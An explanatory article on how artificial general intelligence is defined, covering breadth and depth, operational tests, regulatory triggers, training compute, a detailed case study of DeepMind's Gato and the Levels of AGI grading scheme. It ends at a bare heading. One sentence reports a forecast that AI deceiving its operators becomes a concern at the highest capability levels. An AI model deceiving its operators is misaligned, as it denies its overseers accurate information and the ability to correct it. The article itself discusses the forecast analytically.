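# Breadth and depth in working definitions of artificial general intelligence

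## What breadth, depth and an operational definition mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad and as strong as a human's. Beyond that, people disagree about which abilities count, which humans set the standard, and whether the system must also do paid work or run without supervision. The disagreement now has practical consequences because companies have written AGI into contracts and safety policies, and legislators have written the related idea of a "general-purpose" model into law. A company's duties or a business partner's rights can depend on whether a particular system counts as general.

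### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Gubrud feared that fully automated military production would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable. The paper described AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. It had to be able to replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, but it did not have to be conscious or built like a brain.

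AI researchers arrived at the same words separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative. Friends received an email asking for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". This is Goertzel's account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book was published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006) and gave the field its name. The first AGI workshop met in Bethesda that year, and the first full conference in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the workshop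 revealed many researchers who had kept quiet about such ambitions because they feared for their reputations.

The opening chapter of *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Pennachin and Goertzel, described the goal as a program that solves complex problems in many different domains and "controls itself autonomously". The book's editors wanted a contrast with "narrow AI", meaning programs that play chess or diagnose illnesses and do nothing else. This early definition combined range with independence, which later definitions have mostly had to separate.

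### Breadth and depth

The standard terms come from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems by level. Depth, or performance, is how well a system does a task compared with people. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a stated level of performance.

A rudimentary autocomplete program is broad and shallow. It can try to complete any text, including a legal brief, a love letter or a physics paper, but it will do so badly. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is narrow and deep. Morris and colleagues rate it above the world's best scientists at that task, which is the only one it does. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind agent, used one network to do hundreds of tasks, mostly with modest skill, so it is closer to the autocomplete program than its number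 of tasks suggests.

Breadth is the number of tasks t on which a system's score s(t) is at least the pass mark θ, so it has no value until someone sets θ. Suppose that, on a list of 100 tasks, system A outperforms 20% of skilled adults on 90 tasks and fails the rest, while system B outperforms 99% on one task and cannot attempt the others. If the pass mark is the 10th percentile, A has a breadth of 90 and B has a breadth of 1. If it is the 50th percentile, A's breadth falls to 0 and B's stays at 1, so B becomes the broader system even though neither has changed. A regulator therefore learns very little from the claim that a system "does 600 tasks" without the pass mark.

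### Four things that "general" can mean

Breadth of what, though? People use "general" for at least four properties, and a system can have any one of them without the rest.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or motor commands. Google's PaLI takes in two modalities, images and text, but Morris and colleagues list it under narrow AI, as a system for the single task of answering questions about images.

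Counting tasks gives a different measure of breadth. BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models, contains 213 tasks, including evaluating logical expressions and identifying the legal moves in a chess position. A model can attempt them using only text. Many tasks can also fall within one domain, meaning a field of knowledge such as chess, law or chemistry. A program that plays chess, annotates games, composes problems and coaches beginners does four tasks in one domain.

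A system can also cover many domains while performing few tasks. IBM's Watson became famous for answering quiz questions on almost any subject, which is roughly one task across many domains. Cyc is an older example, whose staff have been entering common-sense knowledge into a database by hand, as logical formulas, since the 1980s. Pennachin and Goertzel thought the database useful and the reasoning engine interesting, but they judged that the whole system covered only a small part of what an intelligent mind needs.

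The last element is the ability to learn new tasks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. The same learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own network, which began training with no skills. AlphaZero could therefore learn new tasks, but only within one modality and one narrow area of human activity.

Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a system must do tasks "out of the box" or only be able to learn them, a distinction made by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction between "task-breadth" and "task-transfer" definitions. For a regulator, a single product can fall on both sides. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General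 Purpose AI Systems*, give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The game had one purpose, but with the right prompts its players could use everything else GPT-3 could do.

### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational when it states a test whose result people with opposed interests could agree on. For example, a developer who wants to avoid a duty and an official who wants to impose it should both be able to watch the test and reach the same answer. "As capable as a human" is not operational, because each of them can interpret it to suit their own interests.

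The list of tasks is the first blank, and how finely the work is divided matters as much as which work is included. O*NET, a US database of occupations, has one list of about 19,500 task statements and another of about 300 broader work activities. Uuk and colleagues point out that "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks in the longer list. A system that could do all the work in the database would score about 19,500 or 300, depending on the list used. Burnell and colleagues add that testers should keep test items private, since a model may have been trained on public ones and could reproduce the answers from memory.

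Definitions also differ in which people they compare a system with. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the AI companies' definitions leave open whether the comparison is with the best human, a random one or an average. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so that English writing is measured against fluent, literate adults. Burnell and colleagues would instead sample adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. A program that translates Finnish about as well as a weak professional translator is better at it than nearly every adult, but worse than most translators.

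Goldfeder and colleagues object to using humans as the yardstick at all. They argue that humans are specialists in what evolution required of them. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is far weaker than an ordinary chess program, so calling him good at chess only means that he is good for a human. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough of those. Goldfeder and colleagues may well be right about the word "general", and Pennachin and Goertzel conceded long before them that human intelligence is "not all that general". But a law or contract can still use human performance as a standard without implying that humans are good at everything,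 as long as it specifies which humans.

The pass mark sets how well the system must do on each task and what share of the tasks it must do that well. Definitions tend to be vaguest about the share. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) singles out the word "most", which OpenAI's definition uses without giving a number.

Someone also has to judge whether a system meets the definition, and Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. Independence matters because, according to Uuk and colleagues, a developer that faces extra scrutiny above a threshold has a motive to misrepresent what its system can do.

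The last thing a definition must specify is how much help the system gets. Morris and colleagues estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 performs at the 90th percentile or better of skilled adults, but perhaps only around the median in ordinary use, because most people cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. Expert prompting is therefore needed to measure what a system can do, whereas a test with ordinary users measures what most people will get from it. For a safety duty, the expert test seems better because the user who poses the risk may be an expert. Tools are another form of help. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools and give the human sample the same tools. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on the software around it.

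In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally claims that the statement "this system is an AGI" is undefined until the speaker specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time, computing power and tool use. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as an AGI, so no certificate of generality can hold in all circumstances. A contract can rely on a fixed test on a fixed date instead.

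One proposal from the drafting of the EU's AI Act shows what an operational definition might look like. Uuk and colleagues report a suggestion by Moës that a system should count as general-purpose if it scores above x% on a standard EU test suite, run by a European Benchmarking Institute. This definition has a place for the tasks, the pass mark and the judge, but it leaves the pass mark unspecified, and it needed a test suite and an institute to run it.

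### Triggers, their errors, and training compute

A trigger is the condition in a contract, policy or law that imposes a duty or ends a right. It can produce a false alarm, where a system meets the condition but does not warrant the duty, or a miss, where a system warrants the duty but does not meet the condition.

The EU's 2022 draft wording risked false alarms because it covered any system that its provider intended for "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or translation. Uuk and colleagues warned that this might include even linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups said that their products were general-purpose systems under the draft, and another 13% could not tell. Conversely, a trigger that requires competence at ten distinct tasks would miss a program that designs nerve agents superbly and does nothing else.

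Moving the threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. If the law required one task instead of ten, it would catch the nerve-agent program along with every spam filter in Europe. No task threshold separates the two, because the program's danger doesn't depend on how many tasks it can do. Whether a trigger is in error also depends on the duty it imposes. A system may warrant a short public description but not locked-down servers, so the same trigger can be right for the first duty and a false alarm for the second. A trigger that fires a year after the danger arrives also counts as a miss for that year.

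Some triggers count training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, instead of testing abilities. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip that performs 10^15 of these per second does 10^22 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, and a thousand such chips do 10^25 in the same time. (Chip makers quote operations per second, which measures speed rather than the total.) More compute often brings more ability, and Uuk and colleagues note that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may manage tasks that one trained with 10^20 cannot. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it measures input, and a developer can use the same 10^24 FLOP to train a model in one skill or in hundreds.

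### Three families of definition

Definitions of AGI use different criteria. Some are based on breadth, so a system counts as AGI when it does enough different tasks well enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, uses a large set of tests of specific mental abilities, with a well-educated individual as the standard.

A second family of definitions is based on economic value, usually the ability to do people's jobs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that such a definition measures the consequence society cares about, but mixes what a system can do with facts about cost and adoption. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing by an organisation that tests AI models, keeps closer to ability. Its working definition is AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last months.

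The third family of definitions is based on autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe as the capacity to operate without external guidance. The families overlap, and OpenAI's 2018 Charter draws on all three in defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But autonomy is a separate property from the other two. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) observes that a system can have every listed mental ability and not exercise any of them on its own initiative, and Morris and colleagues point out that the builders of an AGI could choose to let it act only on request. A system can also be autonomous with only one task, like a thermostat that runs all winter without guidance.

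## Gato: one network, hundreds of tasks, modest skill

DeepMind's Gato, published in May 2022, is a generalist agent, meaning a single network that acts in many different environments. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same weights play Atari games, caption photographs, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. AlphaZero, by contrast, needed a separate network for each of its games. Gato is a good system for trying out definitions of generality because Reed and colleagues measured it on so many tasks.

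### From pixels and torques to one sequence

Gato works like a language model, which takes in a sequence of tokens (small units of data, such as fragments of words) and predicts the next one. DeepMind converted other kinds of data into tokens too, so that a single network could predict the next word of a chat or the next movement of a robot arm.

Gato converts each kind of data differently. It splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0. It cuts images into squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and each square takes one place in the sequence. Button presses become whole numbers below 1,024. Joint torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints) vary continuously, so Gato scales each one to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbers the bins from 32,000 upwards. A scaled torque of 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. The numbers for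 buttons overlap with those for text, so token 5 can be a piece of a word or a button on a games console, depending on the context.

The tokens then go into a fixed order. For each moment of a game or robot task, the observations come first, then a separator, then the action. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes the sequence. Gato's has 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Training changes them so as to reduce

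L = −Σ m_l · log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_(l−1)),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token s_l that really came next, given all the tokens before it. The factor m_l is 1 if the token is text or an action and 0 if it is an image square or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learns what to write and what to do, but does not learn to predict what the camera will show next.

Gato learned the simulated tasks by imitating other programs, with no trial and error of its own. DeepMind first trained specialist agents on these tasks by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) and recorded their attempts. It then trained Gato on the episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's score.

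Some tasks look identical at the start. The same arm and blocks can be used to stack red on blue or blue on green, for example, so a demonstration shows Gato which task to perform. DeepMind began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, where the goal was visible. In use, the prompt is normally the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. The environment then supplies an observation, Gato produces an action token by token, software converts the tokens into a button press or a set of torques, and the cycle repeats.

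Gato can attend to only 1,024 tokens at a time, which covers less than half a second of the stacking robot's 20-second attempt. The robot acts 20 times a second, and at full resolution the 128 × 128 pixel images from its two cameras use 128 tokens at each step. Reed and colleagues found that an extra memory mechanism helped when Gato was running, but they still list the short window among its main limitations.

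### What the 604 tasks are

Gato became famous for its 604 tasks. Of these, 596 are control tasks, in which the agent acts in an environment, and the other eight are datasets of text or of images with text. DM Lab, a simulator for first-person navigation in 3D spaces, accounts for 254 of the control tasks, or 43%. Another 110 come from four versions of the DM Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to balance and move. One of those versions mainly replaces the joint readings with camera images. Another 79 tasks are Atari games. Only one of the 604 tasks uses a physical robot.

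| What one counts | Gato's breadth |
|---|---|
| Tasks, as Reed and colleagues count them | 604 |
| Control tasks only | 596 |
| Families of control environment, with versions of the same one merged | 11 |
| Broad kinds of activity | about 6 |
| Kinds of output | 3 |

Gato's 604 tasks can be grouped into six kinds of activity: playing games, navigating simulated spaces, moving simulated bodies, handling objects with a robot arm, using language and describing images. This grouping is a judgement, and someone else might count five or eight kinds, but any reasonable count would be far below 604.

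The task count could also have been higher. MassiveText, Gato's main language dataset, contains web pages, books, news articles and code, and it counts as one task. BIG-bench divides text into more than 200 tasks. An evaluator who split up the text and merged the DM Lab levels would describe the same network as mostly a language system that also plays some games. DeepMind also weighted the tasks unequally. DM Lab supplied about 9% of the training data, while the two Atari sets supplied 19.5% with less than a third as many tasks.

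Gato's range of modalities is its more unusual feature. It takes in text, images and joint readings and puts out text, button presses and motor commands, but it cannot produce images. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision-making tasks, and noted that most general agents stay within one domain, such as web browsing or robotic manipulation. Gato can fairly be called broad in modality, but nearly all of its tasks are games and simulations, and Reed and colleagues did not test it on anything resembling a profession.

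### How well Gato does them

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the best sustained score of the specialist agent for that task. Reed and colleagues report this as a share of 604 tasks, which include eight text and image datasets with no expert agent to compare with, but the share is about three-quarters with or without them. The expert is a program, so 50% does not mean half as good as a person, and the score cannot be used directly in a grading system that compares AI with skilled adults, like that of Morris and colleagues.

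The number of tasks Gato can do depends heavily on the pass mark. DeepMind trained it on 45 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as assembling parts. Gato passed 50% of the expert score on 44 of them, 80% on 35, and 90% on 3. On BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions in a grid of rooms, Gato passed 80% of the expert score on nearly every level. It scored 75% on the hardest level, compared with 77% and 90% for two earlier systems trained on that level alone.

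The Atari results are the best measure of how much breadth reduced Gato's skill. Gato reached the average human score or better on 23 of the 51 games in the main set, and more than twice the human score on 11. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same design and size on only those 51 games, it reached the human average on 44. The experts that supplied the recordings for the other seven games had scored below the average human, so the specialist network matched or beat the human average on every game where it had superhuman play to imitate.

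Gato had plenty of practice on Atari, although the specialist trained on nothing else. About 9.5% of Gato's 5.2 × 10^11 training tokens came from the main Atari set, which contains only 1.26 × 10^9 tokens, so it went through that data about 40 times. The difference in practice could still explain part of the gap, but it is more likely that 1.18 billion parameters were too few for everything Gato had to learn, or that the tasks interfered with one another. Reed and colleagues favour the lack of capacity. They had kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time.

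Gato's breadth did not measurably reduce its skill at stacking blocks with a physical robot. Reed and colleagues tested it on five sets of blocks whose shapes were absent from its training data, with 200 attempts per set. Gato succeeded in 24.5% of attempts on one of the harder sets and 66.5% on one of the easier ones, compared with 23% and 66% for an earlier system trained only for stacking. Neither system would be reliable enough to be much use in a warehouse.

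Language was Gato's weakest area. Reed and colleagues call its dialogue "rudimentary" and its replies "often superficial or factually incorrect". They also printed its captions for a series of photographs without choosing the best ones. For one photograph, Gato's captions described a man biting a kite on a construction site, a big truck in a phrase it left unfinished, and a truck with a kite painted on the back. The poor result is unsurprising, because language and image data made up less than 15% of Gato's training and much larger language models already existed. The result still matters for any definition of AGI that tests knowledge or reasoning, because Gato would fail most of such a test regardless of its ability to play games and control a robot arm.

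### Learning new tasks

Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can learn rather than what it can already do. DeepMind hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in the prompt. In early trials in new environments, demonstrations did not significantly improve its performance compared with no prompt. Reed and colleagues attribute this to Gato's context window, which is too short for an informative demonstration.

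Gato's developers tested fine-tuning, which changes a network's weights through further training on a small set of examples. They trained a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on data that excluded four tasks, then fine-tuned it on each of those tasks. They compared it with networks that had less varied training before fine-tuning, or none.

The benefit of broad training differed by task. On two tasks that involve no images, swinging up a pole on a cart and a Meta-World assembly task, broad training gave the best start. On a DM Lab task of collecting apples, training on DM Lab alone did just as well as broad training. On the Atari game Boxing, a network starting from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. Four tasks are too few to establish a general rule,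 but they show that training on many tasks does not always help with a new one.

Gato's most impressive result came from the robot arm. All the stacking in its original training data put red blocks on blue ones. Reed and colleagues spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, then fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated ones. It then succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Whether Gato can stack blue on green therefore depends on whether the test allows fine-tuning. A regulator would need to decide in advance whether to allow it, because people who obtain a model can fine-tune it too.

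### How much compute it took

Reed and colleagues do not give a total for training compute, but they give what is needed to estimate it. Training ran for 1 million steps, and each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

1,000,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 5.2 × 10^11 tokens.

A transformer needs about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token in training. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into the prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameter. With 1.18 × 10^9 parameters, the total is

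6 × 1.18 × 10^9 × 5.2 × 10^11 ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP.

The estimate is plausible given the hardware. DeepMind trained Gato on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips for about four days. At their rated peak of 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second each, the chips could have done about 1.1 × 10^22 operations in that time. The estimate implies that they ran at about a third of their peak, which is normal for training of this kind.

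Training Gato took about 2,700 times less compute than the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Training the Atari specialist on as many tokens as Gato would have taken the same compute but covered a twelfth of the tasks.

### "The game is over"

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, drew a much larger conclusion than the paper did. An opinion article on the technology site The Next Web had dismissed the idea that Gato was a step towards AGI. De Freitas replied on Twitter that it was "all about scale now" and that "The Game is Over!" He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, with better memory and more modalities.

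Reed and colleagues trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and the larger ones did clearly better after training on the same amount of data. This is some, but thin, evidence for a forecast about human-level intelligence, because it covers only three sizes over a fifteenfold range and the test used tasks from the training set.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, responded with the essay *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and argued that larger versions of such systems would stay unreliable without new ideas. The two sides disagreed less about Gato itself. De Freitas answered "Far still" when another researcher asked how far it was from passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

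Reed and colleagues were more cautious about safety than the tweets suggest. They wrote that the tools for reducing harm from generalist agents were "relatively underdeveloped" and needed more research before anyone deployed such agents. They warned that people might trust a robot too much because it seems human, and that bad actors might exploit that trust. Behaviour could also carry over into the wrong setting, such as fighting moves learned from an arcade game. The Boxing experiment gives little reason to fear this from Gato, although it tested transfer into a game, not out of one. They also expected technical work on AGI safety to become harder when one agent operates many different bodies. DeepMind gave no users access to Gato, so they anticipated no immediate effect on society. If a safety duty had depended only on the number of tasks, Gato's 604 could have triggered it, even though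 Gato was a research prototype that chatted badly and stacked blocks successfully about half the time.

### What came after Gato

Later generalist agents are larger than Gato, but most are built by taking a model that already handles language and images and teaching it to act, whereas Gato was trained from scratch. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes one such agent, GEA, from Apple and Georgia Tech, which controls robots, plays video games and operates Android phones. Its developers fine-tuned it on 2.2 million recorded episodes and then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which Gato did not use. GEA succeeded in 90% of attempts on a simulated manipulation test with unfamiliar instructions and backgrounds, and in 83% when a simulated mobile robot had to pick up objects in new scenes. It reached only 44% of the expert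 score on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels, but earlier specialist models scored well below that, so the games were hard for them too.

DeepMind has divided the kinds of tasks Gato performed among several products. SIMA 2 acts in virtual 3D worlds, where it "plays, reasons, and learns with you" (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics* page). Physical robots use the Gemini Robotics family of models. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that version 1.5 could learn across different robot bodies, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a version that controls a whole humanoid as well as two-armed robots. A reasoning model plans the steps and checks progress, while a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into movement. A third, smaller model runs on the robot and can adapt to a new two-armed body, typically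 with fewer than 200 examples. The system as a whole is far more capable than Gato, but it is not one network with one set of weights.

Gemini Robotics 2 had uneven skill. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in DeepMind's own tests, a humanoid picked objects up from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts but from the floor in 45.7%. With five-fingered hands, its success rate was 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. It closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, also noted that dexterity lagged behind the new whole-body control.

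Parada (2026) announced the next version in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on November 10, 2026, a little over three months later. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports some of the results in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Compared with an earlier baseline model, the success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 5% to 100% at picking up pastries with tongs, and from 0% to 40% at folding trousers. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, after a few weeks of additional training, a humanoid took specified car parts from bins and sorted them into trays with 96% success. One failure in every 25 attempts is still a lot on a production line. Gato had more tasks, 604, but only one of them was on a physical robot.

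General-purpose models without bodies are now candidates for the planning role. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (October 2026), which tested several of them on spatial reasoning, reports that Gemini 4 answered 98% of questions from one benchmark correctly and 54% of those from another. The samples were small (20 and 23 questions), but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. Even within one ability that sounds narrow, a model's measured skill can depend on the benchmark.

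### Does breadth still cost depth?

Training one network on many tasks often makes it worse at individual tasks when all the tasks share all the weights. In *OmniActor*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model in several ways and tested it on 90 simulated household tasks for a robot arm. With robot data alone, it succeeded in 63.4% of attempts. Adding data on operating phone apps lowered the rate to 50.5%. Success on one phone test of planning from a stated goal also fell, from 73.8% to 64.7%.

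Yang and colleagues then found that robot and phone data changed the weights in similar ways in the early layers, which process the image and the instruction, but in different ways in the later layers, which produce the action. So the team shared the first eight layers and gave robots and phones separate weights after that. Robot success rose to 69.5%, higher than with robot data alone, and the planning test rose to 77.5%. On a simpler phone test, which spells out each step, the network scored 86.4%, slightly below the phone-only model's 89.4%. The design also requires specifying beforehand whether the task involves a phone or a robot, so one could fairly call it two specialist models that share their early layers.

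Szot and colleagues found the opposite with GEA, which did better when trained on data from several domains together than on each domain separately. Both findings can be true if some mixtures of tasks conflict and others don't, much as Gato's broad training helped with the cartpole task but not with Boxing. Nobody seems able to predict which mixtures will conflict without running the experiment.

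In late 2026, training one model on many tasks could still make it worse at some of them. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a robot model trained on 100 tasks that did worse on 12 of them than a model trained on those 12 alone. The developers then used a set of specialised models, with a fixed rule for which one handles which task. They caution that the resulting gains come partly from choosing the best saved versions and settings, not just from specialisation.

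A broad model can still be a useful starting point for deeper skill. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) taught the on-device version of Gemini Robotics three jobs on a humanoid: packing a box, inserting a bottle into a cup carrier and passing a plate from hand to hand. Outsiders can fine-tune this model through a commercial-style interface without seeing its weights. After training on two hours of human demonstrations per job, it did much better than a leading open model given the same training, but was not reliable enough to deploy. The researchers then let the robot practise, scored its attempts, labelled the better and worse stretches of movement, and used them as further training data. After two rounds of 100 attempts per job, its success rate was close to 100%. A developer's test of such a model before release would have measured its initial skill, which a customer with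 a robot and a few days could then have raised substantially.

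## Grading systems by how well they do most tasks

Turning Gato's long list of scores into a grade requires deciding how far good results on some tasks can make up for bad ones on others. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues allow very little of this. They grade a system by the level it reaches on most tasks, however good it is at a few. Their scheme has six rows for performance and two columns for generality.

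| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator, compiler | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
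| 4: Exceptional (once "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | none |

The ratings date from 2023. A narrow system does a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks". A general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

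### The rule for a grade

To count as Competent AGI, a system must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Suppose that ℓ(t) is the level a system reaches on task t, and q is the share of tasks that counts as "most". The system's grade is then the highest level L for which

(number of tasks with ℓ(t) ≥ L) ÷ (number of all tasks) ≥ q.

A system might be Expert at 30 out of 100 tasks, Competent at 35, Emerging at 30 and below Emerging at 5. If a system must reach a level on 60% of tasks to earn that grade (q = 60%), this one is Competent, because it reaches that level or better on 65 tasks. If q is 90%, it is only Emerging, and if q is 100%, it gets no grade. All three results would be the same if the system were only Competent at the 30 tasks where it is Expert.

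Morris and colleagues decline to set a value for q. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere in the paper, they would accept a system that passes "the majority" of a benchmark, but they also write that a critic can refute a claim of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. These statements are in tension, because if q were 90%, finding a handful of such tasks would not refute the claim.

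The Emerging row is also a problem because it compares the system with unskilled people, while the rows above compare it with skilled ones. An unskilled person cannot read a chest X-ray, so a program is Emerging at that task whether it does slightly better than guessing or falls just short of the median radiologist. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also says that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail.

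A grade based on most tasks can also hide the skill that matters for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system might become strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. Its grade would stay the same while that happened.

### Physical tasks are optional

Morris and colleagues based the scheme on six principles. One is that a definition should cover both generality and performance, which are the matrix's two dimensions. Another is that it should set out levels rather than a single endpoint, and these levels are the matrix's rows. Rival definitions of AGI can fit at different levels. Shane Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Competent AGI, while the one in OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional AGI. Someone who claims that AGI has arrived has to say which level they mean, which makes it harder to change the criteria afterwards.

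Different levels could also carry different duties. Morris and colleagues expect botched work to be a concern mainly at the Emerging and Competent levels, large-scale job losses at the Expert level, and AI that deceives its operators at the Exceptional level and above. These forecasts cover only general systems.

Under the other principles, a system's grade doesn't depend on whether it thinks like a person or is conscious. A system gets its grade by showing an ability in a test, whether or not anyone releases it, so a duty tied to a grade could begin before release. Test tasks should also resemble tasks people value, including social and artistic ones, even if artificial tasks would be easier to score.

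Physical tasks can add to a system's generality, but no level requires them. Morris and colleagues point out that most earlier definitions dealt only with cognitive tasks, and that robots lagged behind software. They accept that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. Leaving physical tasks optional seems right for a definition of intelligence, since a person who becomes paralysed does not become less intelligent. It is less helpful to a safety regulator, because a strong, clumsy robot can injure people whatever its grade.

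Read literally, the exclusion of physical tasks removes only one of Gato's tasks, the one with a physical robot. If moving a simulated body also counts as physical, the exclusion removes at least 156 tasks, about a quarter of the total: 110 from the DM Control Suite, 45 from Meta-World, and the one with the real robot. This broader reading also removes two of Gato's six kinds of activity, and motor commands, its most unusual kind of output. Most of the remaining tasks are video games and mazes. Few people want a machine to play Atari for them, so the principle that tasks should be ones people value may reduce Gato's breadth even more than the exclusion of physical tasks.

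Google DeepMind's later work is more favorable to Gato on this point. Burnell and colleagues list motor control as a cognitive ability, grouping it with computer use and tool use under generating actions. They do not require a system to perceive through every sense, and they leave touch and smell out of the detailed list for now.

### Gato's place in the matrix

Gato does not appear in the matrix, and one can make a case for more than one cell.

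Classifying Gato as Emerging Narrow AI would put it beside SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program from around 1970 that moved simulated blocks in response to typed instructions. Gato was trained on 604 tasks, but a set that long can still be clearly scoped, and Gato's developers chose every task and supplied recordings of how to do it. Gato also failed to learn new tasks from its prompt, and the general column requires the ability to learn new skills.

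Gato could be classed as Emerging AGI, the category that includes the 2023 chatbots, because the standard is low. It needs only to do about as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks. Gato qualifies if fine-tuning counts as learning a new skill and games count as a wide range, but both assumptions are generous. The chatbots, by contrast, could learn at least simple new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no retraining.

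Parts of Gato could plausibly be graded Competent Narrow AI. There is a precedent for grading only parts of a system, since Morris and colleagues give language models that grade for short essays and simple coding alone. Gato matched or beat the average human at nearly half of its main Atari games, so it might be graded Competent or higher on some of them. Confirming this would require new data, because the average human player in such comparisons is not necessarily the median skilled player. Gato's block stacking would not qualify, because nearly any adult stacks blocks more reliably than Gato did.

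Gato's poor conversation alone rules out Competent AGI. Emerging Narrow AI therefore seems the best single grade, with higher narrow grades for a few games. This is awkward because it puts one of the most varied agents of its time in the same cell as a program that worked only with blocks.

### The missing task list
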